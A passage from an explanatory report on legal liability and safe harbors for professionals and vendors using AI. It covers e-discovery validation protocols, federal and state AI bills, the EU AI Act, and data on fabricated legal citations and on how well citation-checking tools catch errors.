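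A company could also make a poor search look good by reporting only the rate of relevant emails among the rejects. If the search had found only 1,000 relevant emails and the rate in the sample of rejects had still been 0.42%, recall would have been only about 20%.

### The protocol in *Broiler Chicken*

The best-known validation protocol comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers in a federal court in Illinois. The court's January 2018 order required a party that used predictive coding to draw three random samples at the end of its review:

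| Documents sampled | Number | Error the sample can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by human reviewers | 500 | Irrelevant documents that reviewers let through |
| Marked irrelevant by human reviewers | 500 | Relevant documents that reviewers overlooked |
| Rejected by the software, so that no person read them | 2,000 | Relevant documents that the software missed |

A lawyer who knew the case well then judged all 3,000 documents without seeing the earlier decisions, which kept the lawyer from deferring to the software or a colleague. The party used the results to estimate recall and shared them with its opponents.

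The order treated recall of roughly 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as sufficient on its own. The parties also had to consider what the search had missed, because a hundred copies of a routine delivery notice matter less than one email in which executives discuss fixing prices.

The order also required similar testing when people had reviewed every document without predictive coding. Courts had long tended to assume that human review was reliable, and research had already undermined that assumption. In 2011 Maura Grossman, a lawyer who later became the special master in *Broiler Chicken*, and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack published *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*. They used results from a 2009 research contest in which teams searched emails from the collapsed energy company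 Enron:

| Average over five searches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Software with human help | 77% | 85% |
| Human review | 59% | 32% |

On average, people on the teams using software read only about 2% of the documents. Peck cited the study in *Da Silva Moore*. It supports only a limited conclusion because Grossman and Cormack chose two of the most successful teams, one of which Cormack had led. The results show that skilled people using good software could match or beat ordinary human review, but not that every product a law firm might buy will do so. The software tested is also long out of date.

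The *Broiler Chicken* tests avoid that problem because they measure the search done in the case. They also work for any product, which makes it harder for one vendor to become entrenched.

### Generative AI review

With generative AI, lawyers can describe what they want to find in ordinary language instead of labeling thousands of examples. The model then marks each document as relevant or not and can write a short reason. Judges in 2025 and 2026 wrote far more about invented citations than about this kind of review. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure have no special test for such review, so the ordinary duties apply. A lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before signing a discovery response, and the effort must be proportionate to the case.

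The reasoning in the predictive coding cases still applies well, since lawyers can sample documents and calculate recall in the same way. A model's written reasons can't replace this testing, because they can be fluent but wrong. Lawyers also need to avoid rewriting their instructions until one sample gives a good result. They need to test the final version on a fresh sample, as with retrained chest-scan software. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through the review, the lawyers need to test the second half separately.

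Sampling may matter even more here because opponents may not be able to inspect the instructions. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California held that prompts lawyers had written to test ChatGPT before suing were protected as attorney work product. The case did not concern document review, but a law firm could make the same argument about its review prompts. If the argument succeeded, the opponent would have to rely mainly on the measured results.

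A medical board could borrow this approach for radiologists by requiring hospitals to have a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans that both the AI and the first radiologist had marked as clear. The second radiologist would not see either result. The sample would have to be large, because tumors are rare among such scans. If only 2 in 1,000 contained a visible tumor, 2,400 second readings would find about five on average.

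Document review and radiology also differ in the errors they can tolerate. A search with 80% recall can miss thousands of relevant emails, and courts accept that because finding the rest could cost more than the case justifies. A malpractice claim is about one patient, and a hospital's good average does not show that its radiologist took care with that patient's scan. Sampling could therefore be used to decide which workflows deserve a safe harbor, but a record of each scan would still be needed to show that the radiologist followed the workflow.

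## AI laws and bills: who is protected and on what condition

Hardly any AI law or bill requires professionals to keep such a record, because hardly any protects them. Most of the protection goes to vendors, and some to deployers. The conditions concern the product or the company's procedures, so a company can usually meet them even if the doctor or lawyer using its tool is careless.

### The RISE Act: immunity for developers

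U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is the federal bill that deals most directly with professional use. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it on June 12, 2025. It would give a developer immunity from civil liability for errors its AI product makes when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client.

Section 3 defines the main terms:

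- **Learned professional:** someone with a license, professional standards and a duty of care to clients, who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools."
- **Developer:** anyone who builds, modifies or controls the product, or sells it under their own brand. A legal research company that puts its name on another company's model would qualify.
- **Error:** false, fabricated or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a failure to do something the product represents itself as able to do.

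Section 4 sets the conditions. The developer must:

- publish a model card before release, describing the sources of the training data, the test methods and results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors, at least as rigorously as its industry peers do
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden prompt and the guidance given to people who rated its answers during training
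- give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the work it suits
- update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails

The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification if they are unrelated to safety, but it must justify each redaction in writing. The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and clients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

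None of these conditions sets a minimum accuracy. A vendor whose chest-scan software misses one tumor in five could qualify by publishing that figure. The idea is that professionals who know a tool's limits can decide when to trust it. This works fairly well for a lawyer, who can respond to a warning about invented citations by looking up every case. It works less well for a radiologist, because a model card that gives the 20% miss rate doesn't identify the scans with missed tumors.

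The 30-day rule also leaves a gap. Suppose the vendor learns on June 1 that its software often misses tumors near the heart. It has until July 1 to update its documents, so a patient whose scan the software wrongly clears on June 20 has no claim unless the vendor's conduct was reckless. If the vendor never updates the documents, a patient harmed in August must still prove that the missing update caused the harm, which would normally mean showing that the radiologist would have read the update and acted on it.

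The bill does not protect the radiologist and could make the radiologist's position worse. Today a radiologist who loses a malpractice case can often ask the court to make the vendor pay part of the damages. The bill grants the vendor immunity from "civil liability for errors" without limiting it to claims by patients, so on its face it would also block the radiologist's claim.

The RISE Act would also change the law on medical devices. After *Lohr*, patients can usually sue under state law over the design of software that reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The Act would override those claims if the vendor had met the Act's conditions. Vendors could therefore get protection at least as broad as premarket approval gives them, without the long federal review that the Supreme Court relied on in *Riegel*.

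If a lawyer pasted ten citations into a brief without reading any of them, the client could argue that the lawyer exercised no independent judgment, so did not meet the definition of a learned professional, and that the developer therefore had no immunity. On that reading, the lawyer's carelessness would strengthen the client's claim against the developer. A court could avoid this odd result by reading the reference to independent judgment as a description of the profession in general.

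The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its text set an effective date of December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

### California: from a complete defense to a piece of evidence

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the legislature's own analyses show how its protection then shrank:

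| Version | Party protected | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anyone sued over a certified AI system | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The developer of a certified system | Rebuttable presumption of due care |
| January 2026 | Nobody | None |
| July 2026 onward | Nobody | An audit is relevant evidence |

Only the first version would clearly have protected professional users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff read it as covering the developer "and any deployer or end user," even if they were negligent. A radiologist using certified software would have had a defense without following any workflow. Lawyers and accountants would have gained little, because the defense applied only to personal injury and property damage.

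The presumption that replaced it was weak as well as narrow, because an injured person could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption disappeared from the bill in January 2026. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not list it among the bill's provisions, although a leftover estimate of court costs in that document still mentions one.

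Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, affirmative defense or presumption. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. No company has to hire one. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the framework as voluntary and says the law takes effect on January 1.

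One clause applies to lawsuits claiming that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI caused harm. It makes the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the new process "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Because the clause covers "use," a hospital or a doctor could rely on it as well as a vendor. But the audits examine internal controls for complying with state law, so they would provide little evidence of whether a radiologist looked carefully at one patient's scan. The clause also doesn't require the system to have done well in the audit.

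The clause may change very little. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that companies could already show a court that they had followed a respected standard. In practice, the clause may mainly spare defendants an argument over whether the jury can hear about the audit.

### Who opposed SB 813

Groups on both the plaintiff and defense sides of litigation opposed the bill. Lawyers for injured people and a coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute objected to the liability shield. The coalition told the committee that developers under commercial pressure could rush unsafe products to market, and it objected to giving a regulator's job to private bodies. The committee's staff added that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards, and noted that the bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

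Business groups opposed the bill even while it offered their members a nearly complete defense. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "acceptable mitigation of risk" were too vague and doubted that the attorney general's office, which was to choose the certifiers, had the right expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to use existing international standards bodies. A defense is less useful to a company that can't tell how to qualify for it, or that expects the voluntary certificate to become compulsory in practice.

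Removing the liability protection seems to have satisfied the Consumer Attorneys, who represent injured people. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from July, lists TechNet and another business group as opponents, but not the Consumer Attorneys. By then the bill would have created a seven-person commission to write AI standards. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Legislators removed the commission from the bill in August.

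The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, still opposed the bill after that change. It complained that the bill did not explain who would identify the standards or how a court would know which one applied. It also feared that the evidence clause would push companies into buying audits to defend themselves in court. If one company can show a jury its audit, an injured person's lawyer can ask why another company has none.

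The alliance therefore wanted the bill to prevent claimants from using the lack of an audit as independent proof of negligence. This resembles Maine's one-sided arrangement for doctors who followed clinical guidelines. The final law only partly provides this protection. Under it, the new chapter does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard," so a claimant can still present the failure alongside other evidence.

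By contrast, a separate California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Presumptions in Ohio and Minnesota

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, keeps much of what California dropped. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains that the state attorney general would license independent verification organizations, which could then verify AI products against particular risks. Both the licenses and the verification would be voluntary. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable if:

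- a licensed organization had verified the product, and the verification was current when the injury happened
- the injury arose from a risk covered by both the organization's license and its verification of the product
- the product belonged to the market segment, if any, that the license specified

The second condition clearly improves on California's first version. Under it, a cybersecurity certificate would not protect a vendor whose software missed a tumor.

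Overcoming Ohio's presumption would be very hard, however. The injured person would need "clear and convincing evidence," a much higher standard than the usual "more likely than not," and would have to prove two things. The first is that the defendant committed at least one of six listed kinds of misconduct:

- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtaining verification through material misstatements or omissions
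- breaking a promise made to the verifier
- failing to meet a condition of the verification
- hiding newly discovered risks or other information that the verifier required
- failing to make a correction that the verifier ordered

The second is that this misconduct caused the injury.

Ordinary carelessness is not among the grounds for rebutting Ohio's presumption. Suppose an expert testifies that the vendor of chest-scan software skipped a test that any competent developer would have run. Under California's 2025 bill, that testimony could have been enough to put the question of negligence back before the jury. Under Ohio's, it would not rebut the presumption unless skipping the test was reckless or broke one of the verifier's rules. Both bills say "rebuttable presumption," but Ohio's version would work more like immunity with exceptions.

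The Ohio bill is also unclear about whom it protects. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's fiscal note describes the presumption as covering developers and deployers. The Minnesota Legislature's bill *SF 4636* (2026) follows the same model but has wider wording. It creates "a rebuttable presumption against liability" in lawsuits over injuries caused by AI and does not name any type of defendant. A radiologist sued for relying on verified software could argue that the presumption applies to doctors too.

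If a court accepted that argument, the radiologist would be protected because of how the vendor built the software, even after only glancing at the scan. The patient could reply that the radiologist's carelessness, not the AI, caused the injury, and the court would then have to separate two closely connected causes.

The Minnesota bill sets no standard for overcoming the presumption. A court would probably apply the general rule on presumptions, which usually requires the claimant to produce some contrary evidence. That could make Minnesota's protection much weaker than Ohio's, even though the conditions for earning it are nearly identical.

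Under both bills, the state must revoke a verifier's license if a product it verified causes a material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to guard against, although the verifier may get a chance to fix the problem. Even excellent chest-scan software will miss some tumors, so the rule, read strictly, would eventually require the state to revoke the license of every verifier of such software. Revocation would also come too late to help the first injured patient, who would still face the presumption because the product was verified at the time.

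The Ohio House of Representatives lists *House Bill 628* as in committee, with no vote to send it to the full House. According to the fiscal note, the bill is expected to affect few cases soon, even if it passes, because the technology is so new. The Minnesota text is the as-introduced version, dated March 2026.

### Virginia's study and the move toward compulsory audits

A January 2026 draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have required verifiers to obtain a state license but given companies that used them no liability protection, whether as a defense or a presumption. Legislators then reduced the bill to a study. Fathom (2026), which also supported this bill, reports that it passed 84–14 and 40–0 and that the governor signed it in April.

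The final version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), requires the commission to report by November 1, 2026. The commission must consider the risks of AI, the available ways of measuring them, existing standards, other states' practices and the cost of a licensing system, but the act does not list liability.

Other proposals would make independent checks compulsory. The California Assembly committee's analysis describes an Illinois bill that would require the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year, and a draft federal bill that would require audits twice a year. Both bills apply to companies building the most powerful models and concern severe risks to the public more than individual errors in professional work.

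### Deployers in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act offered more protection to deployers, such as a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients get an appointment first. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In a case brought by the state attorney general, the court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it had complied with the act's duties. These included running a risk management program, assessing each system's impact and telling people when AI played a substantial part in an important decision about them.

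The duties were compulsory, so the law was a mandate rather than a safe harbor, though that presumption gave some added certainty to those who complied. A hospital that skipped an impact assessment would have broken the law as well as lost the presumption.

The act also contained an affirmative defense that came closer to a true safe harbor. A company could use it if it met two conditions:

- It found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review.
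- It otherwise followed NIST's AI risk management framework or a comparable standard.

This gave companies a reason to look for their own mistakes. California's original defense would have had the opposite effect.

Neither protection ever applied, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. Legislators had postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, which also mentions a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that one of the new bill's sponsors, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called the old law "pretty aggressive."

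Colorado's new AI law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

The repeal shows the risk of relying on a safe harbor before it takes effect. A hospital that spent 2025 building a NIST-based program to qualify for Colorado's defense may still be better run as a result, but it lost the legal benefit before it could use it.

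### The NIST-based defense in Texas

Texas has a similar defense that is in force. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers and deployers. It forbids a short list of practices, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

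Summaries often describe the Texas defense as protecting any company that follows NIST's framework. The text is narrower. A defendant avoids liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including adversarial testing
- by following guidelines from a state agency
- through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework

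The Texas defense does not clearly cover a company that follows the framework perfectly but learns of the problem from the attorney general, while a company that discovers the problem through its own testing can qualify without following the framework. Colorado required a company to discover the violation, follow the framework, and cure the violation. The Texas defense does not mention a cure, though the separate 60-day period encourages one.

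The defense in the Texas act does not apply to malpractice claims, the risk hospitals worry about most. A hospital that misses a patient's tumor may face such a claim, but it has not violated the act, because it did not intend to harm or discriminate against anyone. State agencies can discipline licensed people who violate the act if the attorney general recommends it, but few doctors or lawyers are likely to commit the intentional acts it forbids.

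### Technical standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act protects vendors differently. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that doctors use to diagnose patients, because European law already requires independent assessment of those products. Vendors of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and achieve appropriate accuracy. These requirements are general, so the Act lets European standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards.

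Once the EU publishes a reference to such a "harmonized" standard in its official journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary because vendors may prove compliance in other ways, and in this respect it is a safe harbor within a compulsory law.

The presumption covers only the vendor's duties for the product. Deployers have separate duties to follow the vendor's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system, so a hospital cannot use the vendor's compliance to show that its own radiologists were properly trained.

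Following a harmonized standard also does not block claims for compensation. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke mandatory safety rules relevant to the injury. Following the standard helps a vendor avoid that presumption, but a patient may still prove that the product was defective in some other way.

The timetable depends partly on the standards. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. After the standards bodies fell behind schedule, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules until the standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products. Without published standards, vendors would have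 to meet the general requirements with no presumption of conformity to rely on.

### Proposals for doctors and other professionals

Neither Congress nor any American state appears to have enacted a law that protects licensed professionals from claims if they followed an approved AI workflow. Utah's defense is for chatbot suppliers. The federal rulings on predictive coding come closer, but they do not bar a client's malpractice claim.

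Professional bodies have described careful use of AI without protecting the professionals who practice it. For example, the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI advises lawyers that how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible advice, but a lawyer who follows it still cannot be sure that a court or disciplinary board will agree that they checked enough.

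The American Medical Association has proposed protecting physicians who use AI as intended, which would protect doctors more than any of the enacted laws do. The condition has the advantage of depending on what the doctor does, so a doctor who used software intended for adult chest scans on a small child would not qualify.

But "as intended" is a much looser condition than an approved workflow. It normally refers to the vendor's own stated purposes and instructions, which vendors have a reason to write defensively. Suppose the instructions for chest-scan software tell radiologists to examine every image fully before relying on the result. After a missed tumor, the patient's lawyer will argue that a full examination would have found it, so the doctor did not use the software as intended. The doctor would then face the dispute over reasonable care that the protection was supposed to prevent.

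By contrast, a doctor who consults a general-purpose chatbot about a diagnosis may never qualify for protection, however carefully the doctor checks the answer, if the terms of use state that the chatbot is not for medical advice. Developers of decision-support software that Congress exempted from device law must intend doctors not to rely primarily on its recommendations. The protection would therefore also exclude doctors who did rely primarily on them, though they would need it more than doctors who reached an independent judgment.

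A statute could solve much of this by replacing "as intended" with specific steps, such as requiring clinicians to enter their own reading before seeing the AI's result. A medical board could then check whether those steps helped patients and change them if they did not.

Lawmakers would also need to consider the proposals for doctors and vendors together. If Congress passed the RISE Act and a state gave doctors a full defense, a patient harmed by an AI tool might have only the hospital left to sue if the vendor had built the tool, and the doctor had used it, according to the rules.

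The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has proposed a model act that would license AI providers. Unlike a safe harbor for professionals, a license could make the provider answerable to a regulator. Licensing suits tools that act without a professional checking each result, because there is no radiologist or lawyer whose workflow the law could approve. But a license does not determine who pays for an error, so a licensing law would still need rules on liability, insurance or both.

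### The regimes compared

The table lists the main laws, bills and proposals by the party they protect. It includes superseded versions where the form of protection changed.

| Measure | Party protected | Condition | Strength | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Developers | Published model card and specification, documented limits, updates within 30 days | Immunity, except for recklessness or worse | Introduced June 2025; sent to committee |
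| California SB 813, March 2025 | Developers, deployers and users | Certified product | Affirmative defense | Superseded |
| California SB 813, after April 2025 | Developers | Certified product | Weak rebuttable presumption | Superseded |
| California SB 813, final | Nobody | Audit under an identified standard | Relevant evidence only | Signed September 2026; in effect January 2027 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Developers and deployers | Product verified for the risk that caused the injury | Very strong rebuttable presumption | In House committee |
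| Minnesota SF 4636 | Not specified | Product verified for the risk that caused the injury | Rebuttable presumption, with no standard for overcoming it | Introduced March 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Nobody | None | None | Enacted as a study; report due November 2026 |
| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of therapy chatbots | Filed policy, followed in full, and required records | Affirmative defense to certain state charges | In force since May 2025 |
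| Colorado's 2024 act | Developers and deployers | Compliance with the act, or finding and fixing a violation while following a recognized framework | Rebuttable presumption or affirmative defense, against the state only | Repealed May 2026 before taking effect |
| Texas AI act | Developers and deployers | Discovering a violation by an approved route, one of which requires a recognized framework | Defense against the state only | In force since January 2026 |
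| EU AI Act | Vendors | Following a harmonized standard | Presumption of compliance with the Act's product requirements | Act in force since 2024; postponement of high-risk rules proposed November 2025 |
| American Medical Association proposals | Physicians | Using AI as intended | Protection from liability | Proposed |
| Cicero Institute model act | AI providers | Obtaining a license | Permission to operate | Model legislation |

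## Whether required verification steps catch errors

Replacing a vague condition such as "as intended" with specific steps helps patients and clients only if the steps catch errors. The earlier worked example simply assumed that one check cut the risk of an error from 1% to 0.3%. Some real checks catch nearly every error of a certain kind, while others can miss more errors than they catch.

### Checks with a definite answer and checks of judgment

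A lawyer told to "open every cited case and confirm the quotation" either does so or doesn't, and anyone who repeats the check should get the same answer. An instruction to "review the diagnosis" is much looser. Two competent radiologists can review the same scan and disagree, and one who glanced at it for three seconds could claim to have reviewed it.

The distinction has some support in law. Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) cites a Supreme Court tax case that separated professional advice from routine acts. The article treats checking that a citation exists as a routine act, which means a lawyer cannot excuse a failure to check by blaming the software.

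The table builds on *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), which lists mistakes in AI-written briefs and the checks that catch them. Hicks compiled the list for the nonprofit Free Law Project.

| Mistake in a brief | What catches it | Could an auditor confirm the check later? |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Looking up the citation | Yes, in about a minute |
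| An invented quotation | Searching the text of the case | Yes |
| A real case that a later court overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Yes |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case | Usually, by reading it again |
| A controlling precedent missing from the brief | Doing the research again | Only by repeating the research |
| A concession that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Rarely |

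In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeals court, calls a missing precedent an error of omission. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal such an error "even in principle," because nothing in the brief points to what is absent. This is right about obscure cases but slightly too strong as a general claim, since an experienced lawyer will notice if a famous case is missing.

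A chest scan that software wrongly marks as clear has the same problem, since nothing in the word "clear" points to the tumor.

Even a check with a definite answer catches errors only if someone is responsible for doing it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of these, although references are easy to look up.

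### What the ABA and the courts require

The American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion, Formal Opinion 512, is the main national guidance for lawyers on using AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and fit the amount of checking to the tool and the task, and managers should set clear policies for their firms. The opinion is advisory, but state bars have borrowed from it heavily.

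A commentator in the National Law Review calls one passage of this guidance wrong. The passage suggests that a tool built for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's own experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Light checking seems fine for generating ideas, the passage's own example, because a bad idea wastes only a few minutes. But the critic is right about citations, since personal experience is weak evidence about rare errors. If a tool invents one citation in 80, a lawyer who checks 50 has a better than even chance of finding no invented ones.

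Courts have mostly regulated the lawyer's signature and left the choice of tool alone:

- **Florida:** the Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2026) requires anyone who signs a filing to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." Courts may impose sanctions if they aren't. In a related order, the Florida Supreme Court preferred this statewide rule to differing local duties to disclose or certify the use of AI.
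- **New York:** a policy in force since June 2026 permits AI and does not require disclosure. According to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), lawyers must carefully review AI-assisted papers and "independently ensure" that they contain no fabricated material. Williams explains that this wording comes from a model rule, which applies where a judge adopts it, although New York's general rules on signing papers already bind everyone.
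- **California:** the State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports.
- **Fifth Circuit:** this federal appeals court considered a special rule on AI and declined to adopt one, because existing duties already require accuracy.

None of these rules is a safe harbor. A Florida lawyer vouches for a result, so a lawyer who opens every cited case but overlooks a false quotation has still made a false representation. A judge would probably be lenient, but the rule doesn't guarantee leniency.

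### The count of fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the best-known database of court decisions involving AI fabrications. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports that it listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by November 23, 2026. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

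The number of new cases may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered."

Better models are a plausible cause, but the latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. The trend also looks worse for American lawyers than it does overall. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 207 entries involving American lawyers in 2025 and 361 by October 12, 2026. Most American entries involve people representing themselves.

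Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database tracks decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI, and does not attempt to cover every fake citation. It omits fakes that nobody noticed and filings that lawyers checked properly, so a legislature cannot use it to calculate an error rate or determine what share of errors a required check would stop.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Tests of the tools come closer to providing rates. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), the best-known early study, found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The companies have since changed these products, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

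In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four AI products with lawyers on 210 research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products were accurate 79% to 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The lawyers did better on about a third of the question types. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part.

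Both companies' products did badly in a harder test. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about states' unemployment insurance laws, using answers that government lawyers had compiled over more than six months:

| Tool | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of the true "yes" answers it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
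| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a Stanford research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Answering "yes" every time would have been 50% accurate. The government lawyers had also missed some laws, and correcting their omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so those tools may be somewhat more accurate than the table suggests.

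The two commercial tools make errors that call for different checks. Westlaw's tool produced 596 false positives, many of which a lawyer could catch by opening the statutes it cited. The Lexis tool missed 71% of the laws it should have found, so a lawyer could confirm every statute it cited and still give a client a badly incomplete answer.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested general chatbots in *Who Checks the Citations?*, giving 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checking more than 8,000 citations. The share that were fabricated fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a ten-citation brief would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at the lower rate and about a 49% chance at the higher one. Newer models may do better, as Charlotin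 believes, but the rise after GPT-4o shows that lawyers can't assume an updated model will fabricate fewer citations.

AI can also help check for errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged did contain errors. The GPT-5 agent caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbering.

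These agents can help a lawyer decide where to look first. They are less safe as a final check, because GPT-5 flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that were missing from the free database it searched. A lawyer who deleted everything it flagged would delete some genuine citations too.

### Missing rules or ignored ones

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem of fabricated chatbot citations famous, the judge fined the lawyers under ordinary rules. The Fifth Circuit did the same in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026.

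Firm policies have not reliably ensured that lawyers verify AI output. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer admitted revising a brief with AI without verifying its citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer led the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and a training program that had reached over 200 staff. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not sanction the firm.

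AI products made for legal work have not removed the need for checking. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 case in the Sixth Circuit, the lawyer had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, according to Vaquill. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in another federal case, from October 2026, the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on legal propositions from Westlaw's AI without checking them.

Most of the lawyers' failures therefore seem to come from not following the rules. This explanation is weaker for people representing themselves, who may not know that chatbots invent cases and may have no access to a commercial database. Williams also cites a survey in which almost half of the law firm respondents said they had no policy on AI, and most had never been trained to use it. But lawyers without a policy still had a duty to verify, and Liu and colleagues found that the excuse in several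 cases was lack of time.

Another rule telling lawyers to check citations would add little, but a safe harbor could add a record of the check. Protection against sanctions for fake citations would rarely help the lawyers who qualify for it, because a lawyer who actually opens every cited case will almost never file a fake one. The protection matters for the errors that remain after the check, such as a misread case or a missed precedent. A legislature should therefore decide whether clients ought to bear the losses from those errors, rather than assume that the check has removed them.

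### Doctors who accept wrong advice

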